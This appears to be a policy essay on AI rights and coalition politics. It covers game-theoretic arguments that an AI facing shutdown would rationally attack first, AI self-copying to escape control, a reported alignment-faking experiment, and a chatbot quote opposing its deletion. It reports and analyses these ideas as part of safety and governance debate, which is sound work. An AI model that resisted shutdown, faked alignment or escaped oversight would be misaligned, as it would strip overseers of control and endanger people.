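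Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control every AI system, that AI systems be registered, and that courts be able to read how the systems reached their decisions, so that nobody can use AI to escape liability. They also want developers to adopt "qualiaphobic" neural networks, which are designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Bicameral Labs published a separate paper on the idea, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026). Hoel says using such networks would make it morally consistent to deny AI personhood, because there would be no conscious being to wrong.

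This proposal could appeal to people who worry about AI suffering, but developers would need a way to show that a design had worked. Scientists disagree about whether consciousness depends on the right computation or on living tissue. A network that is unconscious according to one theory might be conscious according to another, so regulators would have to choose between the theories.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

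*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that leaving AI without rights is the greater danger. It models humans and a single AI as the two players in a game. The AI has goals that partly conflict with ours, can plan strategically, and is powerful enough that it might win a fight with humans, though not certain to.

Under current law, the AI is property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner loses money by running it and has good reason to retrain it or switch it off. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to attack first. The AI and the humans can each attack, meaning try to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

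| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

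Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be destroyed. Salib and Goldstein then consider giving it a right not to be deleted or needlessly altered. Humans could still exploit it, but they would have to treat it better, which in the model moves 1,500 points from humans to the AI. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 for fighting. Humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 for leaving it alone, so neither side would want to change its behaviour.

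But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 points to keep the AI obedient. They would then have less than 3,000 left and would do better to leave it alone, in which case the AI would do better to attack. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans give something up each time they treat the AI better. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would be tempted to break the promise while they could still win.

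Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that let both sides gain. If the AI can make enforceable contracts, it might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. It would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 points. A side could win 5,000 points by attacking, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than an attack could have won.

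| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The model doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious, so a safety advocate who thinks machines feel nothing could support these rights. Someone who cares about AI suffering might think these rights leave out what matters most.

### The assumptions behind the game

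Each side still has reason to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose that continued trade is worth 6,000 in total and that each side must choose once between trading and attacking. The AI should trade only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans will too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. If trade is worth only 5,001, the AI has to be almost certain that humans will trade. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large and think granting rights early would show AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

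The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value a future gain less than a present one. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. With their numbers, if each trade is worth at least 0.06% less than the one before, the trades' total value never exceeds 5,000. At one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that expected a newer AI to replace it within months might discount the future more than that. The payoffs are illustrative, and larger gains from each trade would allow a larger discount.

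Humans also have to keep offering something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which explains why a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes even though she could do them faster herself. In the same way, a very capable AI might pay people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein concede that this arrangement could fail if, for example, the AI's growth were limited by energy that people need to survive.

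Treating all humans as one player and all AI systems as another is a further simplification. A developer might break a contract that the rest of humanity wanted to honour. One AI system might attack while thousands of others were trading peacefully, and humans might then retaliate against all of them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make a catastrophe worse. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed trade or feared a fight, and then attack. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. The systems might also have to report how they used computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Salib and Goldstein even want people to develop an off-switch, which needn't be perfectly reliable, because any real chance of losing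 gives the AI a reason to avoid conflict.

Salib and Goldstein expect that if the rights turned out to be a mistake, a frightening attack would unite people against AI and the rights wouldn't stop them from acting. That should reassure safety advocates who fear an irreversible step. But a peaceful AI system might lose its rights because of what another system did, and its doubts about keeping them would weaken the trust the game depends on. Hoel and Aguirre worry instead that the rights would be too hard to take away.

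Other advocates reach similar conclusions without formal game theory. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI system with its own goals that could be shut down at any time would try either to escape or to win more freedom through persuasion and law. On this view, denying it every legal route makes escape more attractive.

### Where safety measures and AI welfare conflict

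Someone who thinks an AI system might have interests of its own will see the usual safety measures as a moral problem as well as a protection. In a 2025 paper, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observed that developers confine, deceive, monitor and alter AI systems in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if anyone did the same to people. They concluded that the tension between AI safety and AI welfare is moderately strong, and recommended looking for measures that serve both.

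The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic about compromise. In *Full Rights Dilemma* (2023), he calls an AI's personhood "debatable" when it is reasonable to think the AI might be a person and also reasonable to think it might fall far short. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he considers giving such systems partial rights. This would still oppress them if they really were persons, yet it would also hinder shutdown, testing, confinement and retraining. Even with partial rights, a large number of debatable persons could sway elections. Schwitzgebel defends AI rights, so it carries some weight that he agrees with Bengio that they would make AI safety harder.

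### Suspension as a compromise

Alexander and Simon think the law can protect future AI persons and still require an off-switch. They start from *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), which distinguishes the legal personhood of a company from the legal identity of a natural person. A government can already dissolve a company, so an AI with only company-style personhood would raise no new problem. A problem arises only if the law recognises an AI as a natural person with rights that no government can revoke.

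Alexander and Simon assume that the most important of these rights would be a right to continue existing. Deleting an AI system would violate this right, but suspending it would not if somebody preserved its weights and current state, because it could later resume where it had stopped. Suspension would restrict the system's liberty, but courts already let governments restrict people's liberty through quarantine, pretrial detention and involuntary psychiatric treatment. Their research group, the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, made this argument more bluntly in an earlier post: "we put humans in jail all the time, why not AI?"

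Suspension may even be easier to justify than jail. A prisoner experiences captivity and loses years of life, while a suspended AI would experience nothing and wouldn't age. Courts that balance rights also look for the least restrictive measure that will work. If suspending an AI protected the public, courts would have little reason to allow its deletion.

Alexander and Simon describe how a government might do this. A monitoring AI without personhood would watch for signs of danger and could suspend a system immediately. For the monitor, they suggest Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed design for a highly intelligent AI with few ways to act on the world and few lasting goals. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the suspended system. A representative would speak for the system while it was inactive, and the system could appeal. At each later review, the government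 might have to show why the suspension should continue.

Alexander and Simon also think the guarantee would make AI systems less likely to resist. A system that expects deletion could lose everything by cooperating, while one that expects a pause and a fair hearing risks much less. Salib and Goldstein disagree. They argue that a right not to be deleted would demand too much of humans for their promise to be credible, and they would rather start with company-style rights. Alexander and Simon answer that when survival is at stake, only the irrevocable rights of a natural person may be enough to secure cooperation.

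### When suspension may not be enough

Suspension works best when a system runs on hardware that the authorities control. If a system has already copied itself to servers abroad, a court can order every copy suspended but can't enforce the order. An order to delete the copies would fail for the same reason, so this case shows the limits of law more than a weakness in Alexander and Simon's choice of suspension over deletion.

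Preserving a dangerous system is a harder problem. Suppose a model has helped someone design a biological weapon. Deleting every copy would prevent theft, but if a court requires the developer to preserve the weights, a foreign government or a dishonest employee might steal them and run the model again. A court could reasonably decide that no storage was secure enough and that deletion was the least restrictive measure that would work. Alexander and Simon admit that their approach leaves some risk, including that a restored system will cause harm again.

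They also acknowledge that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. They propose regular review, and perhaps requiring the government to fund research into making suspended systems safe. If that research failed, the government would have to keep paying to store a system it considered too dangerous to restart, or admit that the suspension was permanent.

The number of cases could also overwhelm the process. If there were ten million AI persons and the monitor wrongly suspended 1% of them each year, the boards would have 100,000 needless cases. If the boards took shortcuts, AI systems would have less reason to trust the process. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that suspending a system because of what it might do is probably the most controversial part of their plan, though American law already permits some detention based on predicted danger.

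Developers do much of their safety work by retraining models, and the compromise would make this harder. Alexander and Simon would allow mandatory retraining as a kind of treatment, but only under the strictest scrutiny by the courts. A developer might need a court hearing before correcting behavior that it can now fix in an afternoon.

The plan also depends on recognising the right systems as persons. Alexander and Simon suggest requiring a strong tendency to act morally and an ability to keep promises, so a system that nobody could make safe probably wouldn't qualify. But a system that was good at deception might pass the test and gain legal protection. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations.

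### Laws that would force a choice

A law requiring developers to delete any model that had escaped their control would divide people by whether they want to protect AI interests, which might not match whether they support AI rights. Alexander and Simon would want the model suspended first, and deleted only after a trial, if at all. Salib and Goldstein could be more flexible, because they favour AI rights for the sake of human safety and say that overriding those rights for the same purpose has lower moral stakes. Anthropic, which helps fund the campaign for stronger AI rules, would face an awkward choice, because it has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

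A ban on AI personhood would put Salib and Goldstein at odds with the Future of Life Institute, because it would outlaw the contracts and property their plan depends on. Many welfare researchers could accept a ban more easily, since their goals don't depend on personhood. The institute's alliance with religious conservatives might bother them more than the ban, especially if a bill also declared that AI could never be conscious.

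Limits on AI welfare research would create another division, this one among opponents of AI personhood. Suleyman's argument could support such limits. Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood as firmly as he does, but their qualiaphobic networks, which are meant to avoid consciousness, require a science of machine consciousness. A broad limit on that research might stop anyone from checking whether the designs worked.

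Because each of these laws would divide the same people differently, opponents on one could still be allies on another. A lasting split is more likely if a single bill combines these issues. For example, if a bill banned AI personhood, declared AI non-conscious and required deleting an AI system after a serious incident, Alexander, Salib and the welfare researchers would all have reason to oppose it.

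### Ties within the safety field

Researchers on both sides have worked together for years. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety and helps run the Center for Law and AI Risk. Goldstein is a research affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, and he and Salib thank participants in a workshop there for comments on their article. Bengio and Simon wrote about AI consciousness with Long and Schwitzgebel. These contacts make it easier to disagree without treating each other as enemies. Welfare research and the safety coalition also both have roots in effective altruism, so both sides could lose support if they quarreled openly.

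These writers also agree more on current policy than their papers on rights suggest. Alexander and Simon don't advocate building AI that would deserve personhood. They describe a ban on developing it as a possible "plan A" and their own proposal as "plan B". Salib and Goldstein say that a law against creating dangerous AI until people know how to make it safe "might be wise, if feasible". Hoel and Aguirre want companies to build AI that can't be conscious. All of them could support slower development today, but that agreement will be less useful if a company builds the kind of system they disagree about.

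The dispute could also bring the rest of the pro-regulation side closer together. Critics who concentrate on present harms have often distrusted safety groups, but many of them reject AI rights. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, want people to answer for the machines they build. They describe how Elon Musk's AI company blamed a code update when its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, but later told a court that Grok's outputs were protected speech. A safety group that opposed AI personhood could work with these critics on liability, even if it lost the support of a few legal scholars.

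Those scholars have begun to compete with the Future of Life Institute for attention. On 2 December 2026, the day *The Rights Monster* appeared, the institute released a podcast episode with Aguirre, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, which presents citizenship and the rule of law as "the foundations of AI safety", spent much of 2026 arguing against personhood bans through research, newspaper articles and a workshop presentation in Cambridge. This is the closest the safety field has to rival campaigns, though the two sides compete mainly through publications. Alexander and Simon still propose having AI persons monitored by a system that Bengio designed.

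## What would show that coalitions are beginning to realign?

People have so far argued about AI rights mostly in papers and podcasts. A realignment would also change which organisations work together and for how long. Political scientists look for such changes in public statements, surveys of the people involved, lobbying disclosures, and records of campaign and grant money.

### How researchers find coalitions

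Researchers usually begin by coding public statements, or sorting them into categories they can count. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) codes testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, statement by statement, to find recurring themes.

Discourse network analysis links organisations that endorse the same claims. Leifeld (2016), in *Policy Debates as Dynamic Networks*, applied the method to German pensions and found that the competing coalitions grew further apart in the late 1990s, before the country turned to private pensions in 2001. The network can therefore change before the law does.

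Each coded statement records the speaker, the claim, whether the speaker supported or rejected it, and the date. Garic and Leifeld used this method to study Britain's response to COVID-19. For each pair of organisations, they counted the claims on which the two agreed and subtracted those on which they disagreed. They linked the pair only if the result was positive, then divided it by the average number of claims the two had commented on, so that an organisation wouldn't appear to be everyone's ally just because it commented on many claims.

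Suppose an AI rights group and a developer agree on four claims and disagree on one, for a net agreement of three. If the group commented on five claims and the developer on seven, the average is six, so the link between them has a strength of three divided by six, or 0.5. After all the links are added, software repeatedly removes the link that does the most to connect separate parts of the network, until distinct clusters remain.

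Researchers can also link claims instead of speakers. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021), a paper on newspaper coverage of refugees in Germany, explains this method. In debates about AI, it would show whether people who say that AI systems have interests are also starting to say that regulators shouldn't monitor those systems.

Newspapers are a biased source because editors favour conflict and prominent speakers, and industry groups may avoid stating unpopular positions publicly. People may also change their words without changing their beliefs. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) places Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, near the middle of its scale in 2020 and strongly on the side of technology in 2025, but the scores alone can't show whether his beliefs changed. Above all, two organisations can make identical claims without having spoken to each other.

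Surveys can fill that gap by asking organisations whom they work with, as researchers did in the Swiss disputes. But surveys are worse at measuring change, because people misremember their past allies and many don't answer follow-up surveys.

Funding is easier to trace, but the records appear slowly. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* used tax documents to trace $125,000 from Hopelab and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation to Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. The latest documents available covered 2024, so a grant made today might not become visible until 2028. A grant also doesn't establish who influenced whom, as is true when drug companies fund patient groups.

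### Thirty years of German energy politics

Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019), in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, used discourse network analysis to trace a past realignment in German energy policy. They collected 3,387 articles from one German newspaper, covering three parliamentary terms between 1983 and 2013. One researcher coded the articles and another checked the coding. This yielded 3,900 statements supporting coal, nuclear power or renewable energy, made by 288 organisations and other actors.

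In the first term (1983 to 1987), most actors supported coal, nuclear power or both. By the last term (2009 to 2013), the renewable energy coalition was the largest. Schmid and colleagues found that the actors had changed in four ways. Some disappeared, like the nuclear business of Siemens, which had built all 17 of Germany's nuclear plants and left the industry in 2011. Others were new, like the green electricity company Naturstrom. The Social Democrats left the nuclear coalition, and the Christian Democrats began to support renewables.

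The coalition that defended renewable energy grew partly because new companies and associations joined it. They had never been on the other side, and subsidies had created the market for them. Something similar could happen with AI if Delaware's trial produced a trade association of AI-run companies. That would change the balance between coalitions even if every safety group kept its old allies.

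A new link in the network may not mean that a party has changed its priorities. The network links the Christian Democrats to renewables in the second term (1998 to 2002), but parliamentary records show that they still wanted an energy supply based mainly on coal and nuclear power, with a small role for renewables. Schmid and colleagues coded only supportive statements, so a party could gain a link by praising wind power while doubting that it would ever matter much. In a network coded this way, an AI company that spoke kindly of AI welfare would gain a link to it even if it gave the issue little priority.

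The study also has gaps of seven and eleven years between its three periods, so it doesn't show exactly when the changes happened. For AI policy, researchers would need to code statements every year and include rejections as well as support.

Researchers would also need a starting point for comparison. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* (2025), a conference paper, identifies two American coalitions, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. In Germany, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, coded 6,421 statements about AI and found a fragmented debate in which most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. Both studies sort people by already familiar concerns. Unless researchers add a category for the legal status of AI systems, they could miss the division they are looking for.

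Early clusters of organisations may not last. Garic and Leifeld describe three stages in how coalitions form around a new subject. At first, most organisations loosely support whatever solutions are on offer, while a few with narrow interests protect their own members. Both groups then split into smaller ones, which combine into two stable coalitions only in the third stage. AI rights is probably still in one of the first two stages, so a new partnership is weak evidence of where either partner will end up.

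### What simulated policy actors can add

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to simulate how coalitions form. Each agent played a government, company or other organisation, based on its public record, and could propose joint action to a named partner. Of the 74 proposals, 14 went to a partner that had independently proposed to the same agent, which made seven mutual coalitions. A similar simulation could help analysts choose which pairs of organisations to watch before a vote on an AI rights bill.

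A simulation can't show that rights groups and AI companies have joined forces. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of the 77 coalitions that the agents formed included members from both the United States and China. When Le and colleagues told the agents to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A researcher could just as easily produce an alliance between rights groups and AI companies by telling the agents to form one. The agents also know only what is on the public record, which includes few of the private negotiations where many real coalitions begin.

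### Ten signals and their readings

The thresholds below are judgements about what would be hard to explain as a coincidence or a coalition of convenience. Something marked "unknown" may already be happening. For example, lawmakers may have received thousands of comments written by AI agents without anyone having counted them.

| Signal | Where to observe it | Level that would matter | Reading in December 2026 | Possible false alarm |
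|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies fund rights groups | Tax filings, grant announcements | Two companies fund campaigns for AI rights for two years | No known case; UFAIR's funding is unknown | A company pays for welfare research |
| Joint testimony or court briefs | Hearing records, court files | Three joint filings on different measures in two years | None in the Ohio hearings; unknown elsewhere | Two groups oppose the same bill separately |
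| AI interests cited against shutdown or monitoring rules | Company comments, court filings | A company or trade association makes the argument formally | Rights groups make it; no known company has | A company cites its users' rights |
| Organised opposition to exclusion bills | Lobbying registers, repeal campaigns | A funded campaign in three or more states | Scholars object in print; no known campaign | Groups defend rivers or animals, or object to liability rules |
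| A party leader endorses either side | Platforms, speeches, leaders' bills | A congressional leader or presidential nominee takes a position on AI's legal status | Unknown nationally; state legislators in both parties back bans | A leader backs AI-run companies to attract investment |
| Safety groups oppose one another on a bill about AI's status | Testimony, advertisements | Two established groups campaign on opposite sides of a binding bill | Researchers disagree in print; unknown for bills | A quarrel over drafting or preemption |
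| Support for AI rights rises in repeated polls | Surveys that keep the same wording | A rise of ten points over three waves | Moral concern rose from 2021 to 2023; recent trend unknown | The pollster changes the question |
| AI agents generate political comments at scale | Public comment files, legislators' mail | Thousands of comments on AI's status, traced to a few operators, on several measures | Unknown | People use AI to write down their own views |
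| A safety group changes its usual allies | Lobbying records, joint campaigns | It works with accelerationists on bill after bill for a full Congress | No known case | A single bargain over preemption |
| A company accepts binding duties towards AI systems | Its positions on bills | It supports a costly duty that courts can enforce | No known case; existing measures are voluntary | The duty would burden only its rivals |

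Several of these signs are weaker evidence of realignment than they first seem. Conscium, an AI company, gave start-up money to PRISM, which works on AI consciousness, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter. But Conscium had also called for caution in research that might create conscious machines, so funding PRISM is quite different from funding a rights campaign. *Eleos AI Research* describes how Eleos, the welfare research group, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mainly by interviewing the model. An outside assessment requires access to the company's model, but it doesn't make the assessor the company's political ally.

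AI rights advocates already argue from AI interests, but this signal would count only if a company did so. UFAIR's *Public Rights Notice on the Ethical Deletion of AI Advocates* (2025) attributes the line "Erasing us without consent is not safety" to the chatbot Maya. A company that used the same words against a regulator would take a legal risk, because a rights group could quote them against it the next time it retired a model.

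Opposition to exclusion bills is at an earlier stage than opposition to AI oversight. In AI Frontiers, Alexander and Caviola suggested that a federal advisory committee, state committees, universities and think tanks should study AI's legal status before legislatures ban it. This is a proposal from two scholars rather than a campaign, though committee members could later start one.

To detect a realignment, pollsters would need to ask the same people about both AI rights and safety oversight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. Support for AI rights could double without reducing that figure, because a person can want both. The results would point to a realignment if supporters of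 AI rights became less willing than other people to accept oversight and the gap grew from one wave to the next.

AI-written comments are the hardest signal to interpret. The prompts in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) instruct an AI agent to interview representatives and then join a discussion. This might bring in people who would never write to a regulator, but a lobbyist could use similar tools to submit comments from invented people. An official would therefore need to know whether anyone had agreed to be represented by the agents.

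### Which signals come first, and which are hard to fake

Early signals tend to take little effort to produce. The ranking below is a judgement, and a sudden event such as a lawsuit could change the order.

| Signal | Order of appearance (1 = earliest) | Difficulty of faking (1 = hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated comments at scale | 1 | 10 |
| AI interests cited against rules | 2 | 9 |
| Joint testimony or briefs | 3 | 8 |
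| Company funding of rights groups | 4 | 6 |
| Organised opposition to exclusion bills | 5 | 7 |
| Rising support in repeated polls | 6 | 5 |
| Safety groups opposing one another | 7 | 3 |
| Party leader's endorsement | 8 | 4 |
| Safety group changing its allies | 9 | 2 |
| Company accepting binding duties | 10 | 1 |

One person with a budget for computing power could produce the first signal in an afternoon. Joint testimony takes more work but little commitment. Company funding commits real money, but a company can hide it behind an intermediary or create the group it funds, as Philip Morris did with a smokers' group. An industry could use the same methods to run an apparently independent campaign against exclusion bills.

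A safety group that campaigns against its old partners loses donors, staff and friendships, so it is unlikely to do so for show. A party leader risks less by making an endorsement, since leaders can drop a subject that goes badly. The endorsement still matters because once the parties take opposing positions, their members have a motive to follow. A company's binding duty is the hardest of these signs to fake because a court can enforce it after the publicity has ended.

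The strongest evidence of a realignment will probably come only after it has happened, but earlier signs can help researchers decide where to look. If companies began citing AIs' interests in their comments on shutdown rules, a researcher could check lobbying records to see whether those companies had also hired, funded or met anyone from a rights group.

### Why several signals mean more than one

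With ten signals to watch, at least one false alarm is likely. If each signal has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year for some unrelated reason, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is about 65%, but the chance of three or more is only about 7%.

Bayes' rule shows how much each signal should change someone's mind. The odds of a realignment after a signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by how likely the signal is if a realignment is under way and divided by how likely it is if none is. All the probabilities here are invented. The starting point is a 10% chance that a realignment has begun, or odds of 1 to 9.

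| Evidence, in the order it arrives | Chance if a realignment is under way | Chance if not | Ratio | Probability of realignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company funds a rights group | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| The two file a joint court brief | 30% | 10% | 3 | 57% |
| Safety groups campaign against each other on an AI rights bill | 50% | 10% | 5 | 87% |

After the grant, the odds of a realignment are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The probability rises above one half only after the brief, and becomes high only after the split among safety groups.

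This holds only if the signals are separate pieces of evidence. If the company's grant paid for the brief, the brief would have followed whether or not a wider realignment was under way. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the probability would stay at 31%, and the split among safety groups would raise it to 69% instead of 87%. The most informative cluster therefore combines money, testimony and votes, over more than one bill, from people who don't depend on the same donor.

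The probability should fall a little if researchers have looked properly for a signal and not found it, but it should stay the same if nobody knows whether the signal is present. If someone examined every large AI company's grants and found none to an AI rights group, the odds in this example would fall from 1 to 9 to 2 to 27, and the probability from 10% to about 7%.

### What would count against a realignment

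The clearest contrary evidence would be rights groups and safety groups campaigning together for a limit on AI development. They could, for example, support the bill that lawmakers including Bernie Sanders proposed in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A rights group could support the ban on the grounds that nobody should create minds in order to own them, and would then be opposing AI companies on the question that matters most to those companies.

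There is no known joint campaign for the bill. If one appeared, and such a campaign were three times as likely if coalitions were not realigning as if they were, the 87% in the worked example would fall to 69%. By the standard applied to alliances with companies, cooperation on one bill would still be only a coalition of convenience. Cooperation on a second limit, with some agreement on what to do if the first became law, would be stronger evidence of a lasting coalition.

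Shared institutions are already visible, but they are weaker evidence because people who meet at the same events can still fall out, as the Sierra Club's directors did. MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* describes a placement at Eleos for fellows in MATS, a training programme best known for AI safety research. The fellows might help run a workshop for lawyers on AI welfare. Campbell also presented Eleos's work in early 2026 at EA Global, the effective altruism conference, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*.

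AI safety and AI welfare research also share funders. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new AI alignment nonprofit, in its largest grant for technical safety. The Digital Minds Newsletter observed that Good Ventures, a foundation that follows Coefficient's recommendations, seemed open to funding work on digital minds as well. A funder that supports both fields has a reason to discourage a public break between them, and it would lose that reason if it stopped funding welfare research.

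Votes would also provide evidence. If the next Congress debated preemption again and the groups that resisted it in 2025 and 2026 stayed together despite disagreeing about AI personhood, the older division over regulation would still better predict who works together. The same would be true if AI companies began to support exclusion bills, which would mean they valued control of their systems more than the help of rights groups.

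### Warnings that could bring about a split

People who warn of an alliance between AI companies and everyone who cares about AI welfare could help create one. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (2019) describes how repulsion between coalitions makes them more polarised and entrenches their beliefs. People become less willing to accept an argument when they hear it from an opponent, even if they would have welcomed it from a friend.

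Suppose a safety group describes all AI welfare research as propaganda for AI companies. It stops inviting a welfare researcher who favours strict oversight to its meetings, and her grant is not renewed. She then accepts an AI company's offer of a job and access to its models, and the safety group can cite her as evidence for its claim. Anyone keeping the table above might also record her new employer as evidence of a realignment, although her views on oversight had not changed when she took the job.

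Some labels already cover people with very different aims. In *“Rights for robots” and the AI slavery fantasy* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow connects the idea of robot rights to an ideology behind the AI boom, "the desire for a world without people in it". That describes some successionists, but not a researcher who wants to know whether a model can suffer so that people can avoid building one that does. Hoel and Aguirre list a growing commitment to AI welfare among the pressures towards AI rights. They may be right about the trend, but many people committed to AI welfare don't want personhood for AI.

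The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* treats safety groups the same way. It presents Encode and the Secure AI Project as groups tied to the left that helped set Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah against the Trump administration. A Republican legislator who wants AI rules might hesitate to meet either group after reading it. Tennessee and Utah have also banned AI personhood, so being seen as left-wing could separate safety groups from conservatives who agree that people should stay in control.

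Refusing to name any ally of industry would also be a mistake. The National Smokers Alliance would have benefited if its critics had not asked who paid for it. Safety groups can ask a particular rights group who funds it, whether it would let a regulator shut down a dangerous system, and whether it supports any limit on development. An organisation that takes company money and opposes every limit can fairly be called an ally of industry, but a welfare researcher who publishes her funding and supports an off-switch cannot. A safety group that treats her as an opponent may lose one of the few people who can make the case for oversight to people worried about AI suffering.
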